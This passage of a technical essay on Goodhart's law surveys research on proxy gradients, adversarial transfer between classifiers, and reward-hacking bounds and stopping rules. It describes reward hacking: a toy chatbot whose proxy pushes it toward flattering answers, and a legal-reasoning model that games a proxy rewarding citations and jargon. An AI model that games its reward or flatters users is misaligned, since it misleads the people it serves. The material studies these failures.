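However, these methods remove the proxy's random slopes without replacing them with the right ones. If the goal also depends on an uncovered direction, a proxy with no slope there won't push the optimizer that way, even when moving would advance the goal. If resources are limited, the optimizer may divert them from whatever the proxy omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

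Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that leftover starting weights are not the main problem. If a network like Melamed's trains indefinitely, its learned weights keep growing, and the leftover weights' share of the total shrinks toward zero. The random gradient in the theorem is therefore an effect of finite training.

Their own model doesn't depend on the starting weights. The data form several clusters, each with a small random shift away from a common subspace. Because every cluster has a single label, the shifts help predict the labels, and the network learns to use them. Its gradient outside the common subspace is then a combination of accidental features of the training data. In simulations, smaller starting weights and weight penalties made networks only slightly more robust.

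Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions. The number of coordinates rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but the estimated number of directions in which the images vary locally stayed between about 12 and 31. All the networks were about 99 percent accurate, but those trained on larger images were easier to fool with small changes. This fits the idea that networks are easier to fool because of directions the training images don't cover, though it doesn't show whether the slopes in those directions come from starting weights or from accidental features.

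### Text and curved data

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) applies the theorem to pairs of networks. If two networks train on the same data from different random starts, their leftover gradients are independent, and the cosine between them has magnitude at most about 1/√ℓ.

The main example is a classifier that decides whether film reviews are positive or negative. It represents each review as 500 words with 64 numbers per word, which makes 32,000 coordinates, but the reviews occupy at most about 6,000 dimensions. The remaining 26,000 are empty, which gives a predicted cosine of about 0.006. Some of them are empty only because short reviews contain padding, so the number is smaller for the text itself.

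Melamed and Caruana use the prediction to explain the classifier's decisions. They train several networks and look for words whose gradients are short and agree across the networks, since random gradients should be long and vary from one network to another. In a hostile review of an action film, this method selected words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot", while the words with the longest gradients were mostly neutral. This result is encouraging for the theory, but it doesn't directly test the predicted cosine.

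The same reasoning lets us estimate how random a proxy is without knowing the goal. Suppose two proxies share a learned gradient that makes up a fraction *b* of each one's squared length, and the rest is independent. The cosine between the proxies is then about *b*, and neither can have a cosine above about √b with a goal whose gradient lies in the learned part. For example, a cosine of 0.04 between the proxies limits the cosine with the goal to about 0.2. Agreement between the proxies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both could have learned the same mistake from the same data.

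Real data seldom lie on a flat subspace. Photographs of a face from different angles, for instance, trace out a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that a function's values on a curved manifold do not constrain its slopes perpendicular to the manifold. Their result establishes which slopes are possible. Melamed and colleagues list as an open problem which slopes training actually produces on curved manifolds.

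The flat-subspace argument doesn't apply directly to a curved manifold, where a direction perpendicular to the tangent space at one image may lie within it at another. Training can therefore change weights that it wouldn't change on flat data.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space of the data. They used a neural network to generate images of digits from ten numbers, so the images formed a known ten-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space, and then trained a classifier on these images. The part of the gradient in the tangent space averaged 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.10 for a random vector. The classifier was over 99 percent accurate, yet about 90 percent of its gradient's squared length was perpendicular to the manifold.

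The share was no higher than chance before training, rose quickly in the early steps, and then declined as the classifier fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be right on every test example even though its gradient is perpendicular to the data manifold at almost half of them.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, found even weaker alignment for generated face images. At both low and high resolution, the gradients of ordinary classifiers were only slightly more aligned with the tangent space than random vectors were. Earlier, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that when small changes to an image make a classifier fail, the parts of those changes along the manifold contribute very little to the failure.

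These measurements are good evidence that trained classifiers have large slopes in directions the data do not cover, including on curved manifolds. They are weaker evidence that those slopes are random relative to any goal, because they compare gradients only with the manifold, not with a goal's gradient. A gradient can also lie in the tangent space and still point the wrong way. When Bordt and colleagues trained a network on random labels, its gradients still reflected some of the manifold's structure.

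### How much of premise 2 survives

Fitting a proxy makes premise 2 false for the gradient as a whole, but the premise can still hold for the part of the gradient in uncovered directions. The combined effect depends on how much of each gradient lies in covered and uncovered directions.

Let α be the share of the goal gradient's squared length that lies in covered directions, β the same share for the proxy's gradient, and *c* the cosine between their covered parts. If the proxy's uncovered part is random, the overall cosine is

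c√(αβ), give or take about √((1 − α)(1 − β)/ℓ).

The first term comes from fitting, and the second comes from chance. Take a classifier like the one Bordt and colleagues studied, with about 1,000 uncovered directions and β equal to 0.1. If *c* is 0.9 and half of the goal gradient's squared length lies in covered directions, the overall cosine is about 0.20, give or take 0.02. Chance alone would give a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, with either sign.

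Random slopes in uncovered directions make the learned part a small fraction of the proxy's gradient, so most of each step is perpendicular to the goal's gradient. They rarely make a well-fitted proxy's gradient oppose the goal's. In this example, removing the random slopes would raise the cosine from 0.20 to 0.64. A perfect fit in the covered directions would then raise it to 0.71. Raising it further would require data on the uncovered directions, which contain the other half of the goal's gradient.

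All these figures assume that the optimizer can move in uncovered directions and measures its steps by ordinary length. An optimizer that adjusts pixels individually can immediately leave the manifold of natural images. But a chatbot can only produce words, so the uncovered directions that matter are kinds of answers it could write but that the human judges never compared.

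## What do the measured gradients of trained networks show?

Nobody can compute the gradient of a goal that exists only in human judgement, so researchers can't directly measure its cosine with a proxy's gradient. But they can train several proxies for the same goal and measure the cosines between the proxies' gradients. These cosines should be large if all the proxies have learned the goal's gradient well, and close to zero if random slopes in uncovered directions dominate.

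### Five image classifiers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made an early measurement of this kind in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five existing networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Three were ResNets of different depths, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five had learned from the same labels, and each correctly classified 68 to 75 percent of new images.

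Liu and colleagues chose 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For each photograph and network, they computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, which is the direction of change to the image that increases the error fastest. For each pair of networks, they then averaged the cosine between the two gradients over the photographs.

| Pair of networks | Average cosine |
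|---|---|
| ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 and either of the other ResNets | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 and any other network | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet and any ResNet | 0.01 |

These cosines correspond to angles of about 88 to 89 degrees, and Liu and colleagues call the gradients almost orthogonal. This is surprising because the networks had learned the same task from the same labels. But the cosines are too large to be chance, since the measured averages are 4 to 15 times the 0.0026 typical of random directions in a space of this size.

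All ten average cosines are also positive. Random cosines are as likely to be negative as positive, so five unrelated sets of gradients would give this result only about once in a thousand times. A low effective dimension would make the cosines larger but not consistently positive. The networks must therefore have something in common, though it accounts for very little of each gradient.

### From agreement between proxies to agreement with the goal

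In the previous section, the square root of the cosine between two proxies' gradients gave an estimate of how closely either can align with the goal's gradient. The average cosine in the table is about 0.02, so each network's gradient would have a cosine of about 0.14 with the direction they share, and at most that with the goal's gradient.

This estimate assumes that the unshared parts are unrelated to the goal, but the networks might have learned different parts of the goal. In the four-activity school, the gradient of understanding is (3, 0, 0, 4). A test that rewards only explanation and a test that rewards only laboratory work have perpendicular gradients, but their cosines with the gradient of understanding are 0.6 and 0.8.

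Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α or more with a given gradient. Two proxies with perpendicular gradients can therefore each have a cosine of about 0.71 with the goal's gradient, but 25 proxies with mutually perpendicular gradients can't all exceed 0.2.

A similar limit applies to proxies that are not quite perpendicular. If *k* gradients have an average pairwise cosine of ρ, their average cosine with any goal's gradient is at most

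√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

The average cosine between the *k* directions and the goal's direction equals the dot product of the goal's direction with the mean of the *k* directions, so it can't exceed the length of that mean. For five networks with an average pairwise cosine ρ of 0.02, the limit is 0.46. Liu and colleagues' cosines therefore don't rule out a fairly strong relationship between each classifier and the goal. For a thousand networks with the same ρ, the limit would be 0.14.

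The more recent *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied 50 trained versions of a model of the fruit fly's visual system, enough networks for the assumption about unshared parts to matter little. The fly's anatomy fixes which cell types connect to which, and training adjusts the remaining parameters so that the model estimates motion in films. The average cosine between the versions' input gradients was 0.14. By the formula above, their average cosine with any goal's gradient is at most 0.40, only slightly above the 0.37 from the simple square-root estimate.

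### Shared features that people don't care about

Even the direction that proxies share might come from the data rather than the goal. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that some sharing is unavoidable among linear classifiers that separate the same examples into two classes.

A linear classifier with weights w and offset *b* puts an example x in one class if w · x + b is positive and in the other if it is negative. Let w* be the weights of the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between its boundary and the nearest example. A standard result is that

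w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, either +1 or −1, no αᵢ is negative, and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Any other classifier that gets every example right makes yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) positive for all of them. Therefore

w · w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w · xᵢ + b) > 0.

The offset doesn't affect the sum because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Every classifier that fits the examples therefore has a positive cosine with w*, and by the same algebra this cosine is at least the classifier's margin divided by the largest margin. A classifier with a tenth of the largest margin has a cosine of at least 0.1. Two such classifiers can still have perpendicular or even nearly opposed gradients, because the parts of their weights not along w* can differ in any way that still fits the examples.

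The direction w* depends only on the examples and their labels. If the photographs of one category happen to have a faint texture that the others lack, w* will partly follow that texture, and so will otherwise unrelated classifiers trained on the same photographs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, argued that image collections contain many such patterns, which predict the labels but mean nothing to people. The researchers altered training photographs slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled them with the network's answers. The new labels looked wrong to people. But a new network trained on these photographs classified ordinary ones far better than chance, so it must have learned from patterns that people overlook.

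The mistakes that Liu and colleagues recorded also suggest shared features of this kind. They altered photographs to make VGG-16 err and showed the altered versions to all five networks. When two networks both misclassified a photograph, they gave the same wrong category 13 to 40 percent of the time, although there were 999 wrong categories, and "jigsaw puzzle" was a frequent wrong answer.

If the networks' shared direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the goal's gradient, and the unshared parts are unrelated to the goal, each network's cosine with the goal falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Comparing more networks of the same kind would not reveal this drop. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this limit for groups of reward models or other automatic judges. They write each judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error.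 Adding any function *h* to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores alone can't distinguish true quality from an error that all the judges share.

The theorem concerns scores, but the same substitution works for gradients. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need an outside measure of the goal or a further assumption about the errors.

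### Small cosines and long steps

A step along one network's gradient can have a large effect on another network even when the cosine between their gradients is small. Liu and colleagues changed each photograph along one network's gradient and tested all five networks on the result. The changes had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. For comparison, they added random noise of almost the same size.

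| Direction of the change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| The tested network's own gradient | 1–5% |
| Another network's gradient | 7–25% |
| Random noise | 67–86% |

Every network had classified the original photographs correctly, so a step along another network's gradient caused far more errors than noise did. The length of the step partly explains this. With a cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients, a step of 23 levels moves the image about half a level along the tested network's own gradient.

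Even a change that small can matter if it points the right way. In another test, Liu and colleagues searched for changes that would mislead one particular network. Changes averaging only 1.2 to 1.6 levels made that network wrong on every photograph, while the other networks remained 84 to 100 percent accurate. A long step at a poor angle can therefore still work, because the small part of it that points the right way can be enough.

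However, the first-order rule can't explain the whole effect because, as Liu and colleagues point out, gradients change over such distances. They also changed one photograph in the direction opposite to VGG-16's gradient, which at first makes the correct answer more likely. The networks still misclassified it after a much smaller change than in a random direction. On another photograph, ResNet-152 switched between right and wrong answers several times as the change along VGG-16's gradient grew. The high error rates show that the networks are sensitive to similar directions, but those rates can't be converted into a cosine between the networks' gradients.

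More recent measurements show that a small change to the input can turn a gradient sharply. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compares a network's gradient before and after randomly changing every pixel of a photograph by at most one brightness level. The average cosine was 0.64 for a ResNet-50, an angle of about 50 degrees. It was 0.36 for Swin-B and 0.90 for ViT-B/16, both newer networks. In most of these networks, the gradient at the original photograph poorly predicts the gradient 23 brightness levels away.

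### Setting the angle on purpose

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether the angle between two networks' gradients itself affects how often errors carry over from one network to the other. They trained 16 pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Training also pushed the two networks' gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. They then altered images to mislead one network in each pair and tested the other on them. The median rate at which errors carried over was about 92 percent for the parallel pairs and 17 percent for the perpendicular pairs.

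This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the angle between the gradients. It also shows that networks can learn the same digits from the same labels and still have very different gradients, although Adam and colleagues say that balancing perpendicular gradients against accuracy is an unsolved problem. Some errors carried over even between networks with perpendicular gradients, possibly because the test allowed changes more than three times as large as those in most of their other experiments.

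They also report a correlation of at least 0.99 between the cosine and the rate at which errors carry over. To measure it, they inserted noise-removing components at up to three places in one digit-recognition network. They then compared the version with all three components to six versions with fewer. The correlation looks less impressive in detail, because the six versions form two clusters:

| Component at the input? | Cosine with the full version | Errors that carried over |
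|---|---|---|
| No | 0.19–0.25 | at most 0.3% |
| Yes | 0.65–0.77 | 78–96% |

The error rates in this table are for a method that searches for small changes. The component at the input separates the clusters completely, so it alone could account for much of the correlation. In the first row, the cosines are about ten times as large as those of the ImageNet networks, but almost no errors carried over. This suggests that the length of the step can matter more than the angle.

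Dhawan's results are also mixed. Dhawan trained both the fly models and ordinary convolutional networks on the same motion task. The average cosine was 0.14 for the fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size, though the second figure is based on only three pairs. When every change had the same maximum size, errors carried over slightly more often between fly models than between convolutional networks, 61 percent of the time compared with 50. But when each change was only as large as its original network required, errors carried over less often between fly models, 15 percent of the time compared with 29.

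The cosine can be a poor predictor partly because it compares only the steepest direction of each network. Tramèr and colleagues looked for many perpendicular directions that cause errors in digit-recognition networks. For one pair of simple networks, they found an average of 44 such directions for one network, about 25 of which also misled the other. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, about 2 of which misled both.

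The two networks' boundaries between categories were also close together. When Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a direction chosen to mislead one network, it reached that network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the other network's boundary was typically only 0.32 away. Two networks can thus respond similarly to a change of moderate size even if their gradients at the starting point differ. This similarity isn't guaranteed, since Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a version of the digit task in which errors did not carry over between linear and quadratic classifiers.

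### Do larger or better-trained proxies agree more?

The available measurements give little reason to think that more accurate networks have more similar gradients. Among the ImageNet networks, the two deepest ResNets were the most accurate and had the highest cosine between their gradients. But VGG-16, the least accurate of the five, had gradients closer to those of the ResNets than GoogLeNet did. The ResNets' similar designs could explain their high cosines just as well as their accuracy could.

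Dhawan's convolutional networks ranged from about 8,000 to nearly a million parameters, but three pairs are too few to show a trend with size. The fly models estimated motion somewhat less accurately than the convolutional networks, yet their gradients agreed more. Their shared wiring is a plausible reason, since training adjusts only 734 parameters in each model outside the part that reads out the answer. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wiring.

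Some of the disagreement between networks might be local noise of the kind that Jiang and Chen measured. If this noise is independent between networks, two ResNets with otherwise identical gradients would have a cosine of about 0.64. Dividing the observed cosine of 0.03 by 0.64 to correct for the noise gives only about 0.05. Local noise of this kind therefore explains very little of the disagreement, though noise that varies over longer distances could explain more.

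Jiang and Chen found no simple relationship between a network's size and the steadiness of its gradient. The cosine between the gradients before and after the tiny change was 0.83 for ResNet-18 and 0.64 for the larger ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, scored 0.72, within the range of ordinary classifiers. Most of the networks trained to resist small harmful changes scored 0.98 or more. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that such networks also rely on more widely shared features.

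Trained networks can have similar gradients even without such training. *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) compared networks that predict different mathematical properties of knots. For four related properties, the networks' gradients agreed strongly. These experiments represent each knot as a string of letters, which has far fewer coordinates than a photograph, so the training data may leave fewer directions uncovered.

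For reward models, the closest evidence comes from their scores rather than their gradients. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring components on the same human preferences, all attached to one small language model. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. A difference of that size is enough to turn an even choice between two answers into a clear preference.

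The scoring components differed by more than a constant, so the same human judgements can lead to quite different reward models. But the spread of scores doesn't determine the angle between the models' gradients, since two models can have parallel gradients of different lengths. And because the ten components share a language model, they may share errors that don't show up as disagreement.

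## Does the angle between two reward functions predict when optimization backfires?

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues invented small decision problems in which they knew both the goal and the proxy exactly. They measured the angle between the goal, which they call the true reward, and the proxy reward. Then they optimized the proxy and recorded what happened to the true reward.

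### The space of behaviours

A decision problem has states, such as the squares of a grid, and actions, such as moves between squares. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function R assigns a number to each pair of a state and an action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The occupancy of a pair (s, a) measures how often a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later steps discounted in the same way:

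η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

If γ is 0.9, taking an action now adds 1 to its occupancy, taking it one step later adds 0.9, and all the occupancies together add up to 10. The list of occupancies for every pair is the policy's occupancy measure, η. The policy's expected total reward is

J = η · R,

which is linear in the occupancies, even though it can be a complicated function of the policy's probabilities.

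An occupancy measure can't have negative entries, and the time an agent spends in a state has to match how often it starts or arrives there. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. On each face, the agent never takes a particular action in a particular state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has at most S(A − 1) dimensions, or 784 for a 14-by-14 grid with five actions.

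Some changes to a reward function don't affect how it ranks policies. Adding 1 to the reward everywhere, for example, raises every policy's total by the same amount. Karwowski and colleagues remove the components of each reward vector that don't affect the ranking by projecting the vector onto the directions in which the polytope extends. The projected angle is the angle between the two projected vectors. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

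*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the family of measures that includes the projected angle. The plain distance between two reward vectors can be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves the vector a long way without changing the ranking of policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that their measures give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the most true reward that optimizing the proxy could lose. A small angle therefore guarantees a small worst case, and a large angle guarantees that some way of optimizing the proxy would lose a lot of true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that almost all pairs of reward functions are approximately orthogonal under one of these measures. The regret bounds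 cover only the worst case, so they don't predict what a particular optimizer will do.

### What happens when the path turns

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a question in three ways, with these scores:

| Response | Usefulness (true reward) | Proxy that overrates flattery | Proxy that overrates refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Accurate answer | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Flattering answer | 2 | 3 | 0 |

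The policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle with one response at each corner. If the chatbot starts by giving each response a third of the time, its average usefulness is 1.67.

The projected angle between usefulness and the proxy that overrates flattery is 38 degrees. Steepest ascent on this proxy makes refusals rarer and both kinds of answer more common. It runs in a straight line until refusals reach zero, at 40 percent accurate answers and 60 percent flattering ones. Refusals can't fall any further, so the path then follows the edge of the triangle, replacing accurate answers with flattering ones. Along this edge, the proxy rises from 2.6 to 3, while usefulness falls from 2.4 to 2.

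Before the turn, the first-order rule holds exactly because both rewards are linear, so the true reward rises if the angle θ between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. After the turn, the path follows only the part of the proxy's gradient that runs along the edge, at an angle φ to the full gradient. The path's angle with the true reward's gradient is then at most θ + φ, so the true reward can't fall while θ + φ is at most 90 degrees. In this example φ is 71 degrees, so the true reward could fall if θ is more than 19 degrees.

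Karwowski and colleagues prove that φ never decreases along a path of steepest ascent, so the risk grows as optimization continues. This can happen even if the goal has no curvature, because the limits on behaviour bend the path.

The proxy that overrates refusals makes a larger angle with usefulness, 71 degrees, but optimizing it does no harm. Optimization first replaces flattering answers with accurate ones, which raises usefulness to 2. Once flattery reaches zero, it replaces refusals with accurate answers, which raises usefulness to 3. Optimization can therefore backfire for the proxy with the smaller angle and not the larger, depending on which faces the optimization path meets.

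A small change in the angle can also have a large effect, because a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and a small change can move that maximum to a different corner. If a proxy gives 0 to a refusal, 3 to an accurate answer and 2.9 to a flattering one, its angle with usefulness is 17 degrees, and optimizing it fully produces only accurate answers. Raising the score for flattery to 3.1 widens the angle to only 21 degrees, but the chatbot then gives only flattering answers. Karwowski and colleagues show a similar jump in a problem with two states and two actions.

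### How often the true reward fell

For the main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues generated several kinds of decision problem. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, including versions with a cliff that the agent could slip off. Others had random transitions between 2 to 512 states, and others were trees in which each choice led to a new branch. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, R₀ and R₁, and set some of the entries to zero. R₀ served as the true reward, and the proxies were blends of the two:

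R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁.

The researchers relied on near-orthogonality to get a wide range of angles. If R₀ and R₁ are perpendicular and equally long, an even blend is 45 degrees from the true reward, and a blend with t = 0.9 is 84 degrees from it.

They then optimized ten proxies per pair of rewards at 27 levels of pressure. One of their two methods adds a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy and shrinks the bonus as the pressure increases. In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell.

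That figure counts every drop, even slight ones. In follow-up experiments on random problems, the fitted lines imply an average drop of about 1 to 3 percent of the range between the worst and best policies, counting runs with no drop as zero. Wider angles went with larger drops in these experiments, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. A straight-line fit may understate the relationship, since many runs had no drop at all. With closer proxies, the true reward also tended to peak at higher optimization pressure.

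The number of states had no significant effect on the drop. Problems with more actions had slightly smaller drops (correlation −0.06). Karwowski and colleagues call this effect surprisingly significant, but it explains less than half a percent of the variation. The numbers of states and actions determine the dimension of the polytope, so there is no sign here that optimization backfires more in higher dimensions.

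The random rewards also had more in common than the near-orthogonality argument assumes. In most of the problems, both rewards were positive in the terminal states, where an episode ends, and negative everywhere else. Before any entries became zero, two such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.75, as in the earlier example of random numbers with shared signs. The projection removes part of this agreement because it removes any reward that is the same everywhere, but both rewards are still higher in the terminal states. The angles may therefore cover a narrower range than the researchers intended.

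More importantly, each proxy was made by adding a random second reward to the true reward, not by training, so its errors had nothing to do with data or human judges. The 19.3 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often optimizing a learned proxy backfires.

### A rule for stopping in time

If developers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop before the true reward has any chance of falling. Let πᵢ be the policy after step *i* of the optimization, ηᵢ its occupancy measure, J_P its expected proxy reward and ‖MP‖ the length of the projected proxy vector. The rule is to stop at the first policy for which

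(J_P(πᵢ₊₁) − J_P(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ ‖MP‖.

The left side is how fast the proxy would rise per unit of distance in the next step. It equals ‖MP‖ cos φ, so the rule stops the optimizer once θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within θ of the proxy would fall. If the proxy's rate of increase never goes up along the path, the rule gives the best guaranteed outcome of any stopping point on it.

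For the chatbot whose proxy overrates flattery, sin θ is 0.62. After the turn, the proxy rises at only 0.33 times its initial rate, so the rule stops the chatbot at the turn, with its usefulness at 2.4. For the proxy that overrates refusals, sin θ is 0.95 and the proxy rises at 0.5 times its initial rate after the turn. The rule again stops the chatbot at the turn, with its usefulness at 2, although continuing would have raised it to 3. At that point the chatbot still refuses a third of the time. A commenter in the online discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* raised this as a general problem, since policies stopped early remain quite random and may be unpredictable.

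When the proxy is nearly perpendicular to the goal, the optimizer's path can turn very little before the rule requires it to stop. If the cosine between them is 0.01, the limit is about 0.6 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the problems from the main experiment, where they could calculate θ because they knew the true reward. It prevented every drop, but often at a high price:

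| Decision problem | Average true reward lost | Median lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids with random penalties on every non-terminal square | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover the two optimization methods. In the random problems, at least half the runs lost almost nothing. In a few runs of every type, stopping early gave more true reward than full optimization.

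The losses arise because the rule protects against the worst reward function within the angle, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. High dimension makes this caution more expensive. Write the true reward's direction as cos θ times the proxy's direction plus sin θ times a perpendicular error. If the error points in a random direction, the true reward changes along the path at a rate proportional to

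cos θ cos φ + c sin θ sin φ,

where *c* is the cosine between the error and the sideways part of the path, typically about 1/√d in size. In two dimensions, *c* is either 1 or −1. If θ and φ are both 60 degrees, the true reward falls half the time, so stopping is sensible. In 1,000 dimensions, a fall would require *c* to be below −0.33, more than ten times its typical size. The rule would still stop the optimizer, although the true reward would almost certainly keep rising.

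This protection disappears if the proxy is no better than a random direction. With a cosine of 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions and φ at 60 degrees, the true reward falls about 28 percent of the time. So high dimension makes a turn safer for a moderately good proxy with random errors, but not for a nearly perpendicular one. The experiments did not show smaller drops in problems with more states, perhaps because an agent spends most of its discounted time in a few states, which keeps the effective dimension low. The calculation also doesn't apply to a proxy whose errors line up with the behaviour that optimization produces.

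Karwowski and colleagues also describe how to train directly for the worst case. The optimizer maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy. The penalty's strength is proportional to tan θ, which is about 100 at a cosine of 0.01, so avoiding perpendicular movement matters far more than raising the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) likewise trains against a set of possible rewards, but defines the set by correlation instead of angle.

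All these guarantees depend on a correct bound on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. If the bound is too small, optimization can do as much damage as it would without the rule. They also propose alternating between optimizing the proxy and learning more about the true reward. Whenever the rule halts optimization, developers improve the proxy, obtain a smaller θ and continue. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the estimates can become as accurate as necessary.

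### Does the angle measure the right thing?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in the online discussion that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is always within ε of the true value. The option that scores highest on the proxy is then at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. So a serious failure requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. Wentworth's example is a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of what the British wanted until the farms appeared, and then the two were almost unrelated. On this view, assuming a bound on the angle excludes the cases that matter for Goodhart's law.

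The commenter from the first section, probably Turner, also gives a version of the approximation bound for tasks with many steps. The loss can be as large as 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the reward, or 200 times when γ is 0.99. The commenter calls such bounds horrible, but the total reward available also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the possible loss doesn't grow as a share of the total. The more serious weakness is that the bound depends on the largest error anywhere, including in situations the training data never covered.

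One of the paper's co-authors replied to Wentworth that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, including rare ones. A bounty on dead snakes may agree with the government's goal on everything people currently do, but snake farming affects the angle even before anyone tries it. The co-author concluded that the results are mainly useful for training methods that can estimate the angle as they run.

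This reply largely answers the objection to the mathematics, but it makes θ much harder to estimate. A commenter also noted that equal weighting can err in the other direction, since two rewards might agree on many improbable states and disagree on the few likely ones. For example, if two rewards are 1 or −1 for each of a million state-action pairs and have opposite signs on only 100 of them, the angle between them before projection is about 1 degree. If an agent spends nearly all its time on those 100 pairs, optimizing one reward could still be disastrous for the other. A small angle alone would therefore be falsely reassuring, although the stopping rule would still be valid because its proof allows for any such disagreement within the angle.

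Another commenter predicted that the rule would stop optimization too early to be useful. Suppose an agent plays *Super Mario* and its proxy rewards moving right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise with the proxy. Later the agent learns to jump over the pit, and the pit reward falls. To rule out any such decline, optimization would have to stop before the agent learned to clear the first obstacle.

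A respondent conceded that this was at least partly right in spirit but noted that a bound on the angle excludes strongly opposed goals, such as a reward for falling into pits. The respondent also distinguished occupancy space from policy space. In policy space, a small change to random button-pressing might only carry Mario into the pit. A straight step in occupancy space mixes the current behaviour with complete ways of playing, which can include jumping over the pit. Such a step builds in some foresight, which ordinary training may lack. The measured losses partly support both positions. The rule caused small losses in most of the random problems, but its largest losses were in the grids with a cliff, which are most like the Mario example.

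The discussion also raised doubts, mentioned in the first section, about whether training a language model resembles ascent in occupancy space. Karwowski and colleagues expect most optimization methods to roughly follow steepest ascent, but they tested only small problems that a computer can solve almost exactly. Training a language model adjusts shared weights, so one step changes its behaviour in many situations. Its path through occupancy space could meet different faces than steepest ascent would, and it could turn before reaching any face.

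*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained for legal reasoning with a constructed proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward and its correlation with the proxy both stayed near zero. Training pushed the model's answers to the length limit, but the true reward didn't fall. This looks like the wasted optimization that near-orthogonality predicts, though a correlation between rewards during training doesn't measure the angle between their gradients.

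### Finer control of traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed proxy. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They varied the agent's neural network size, training time, observation accuracy and action precision. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped as the networks grew.

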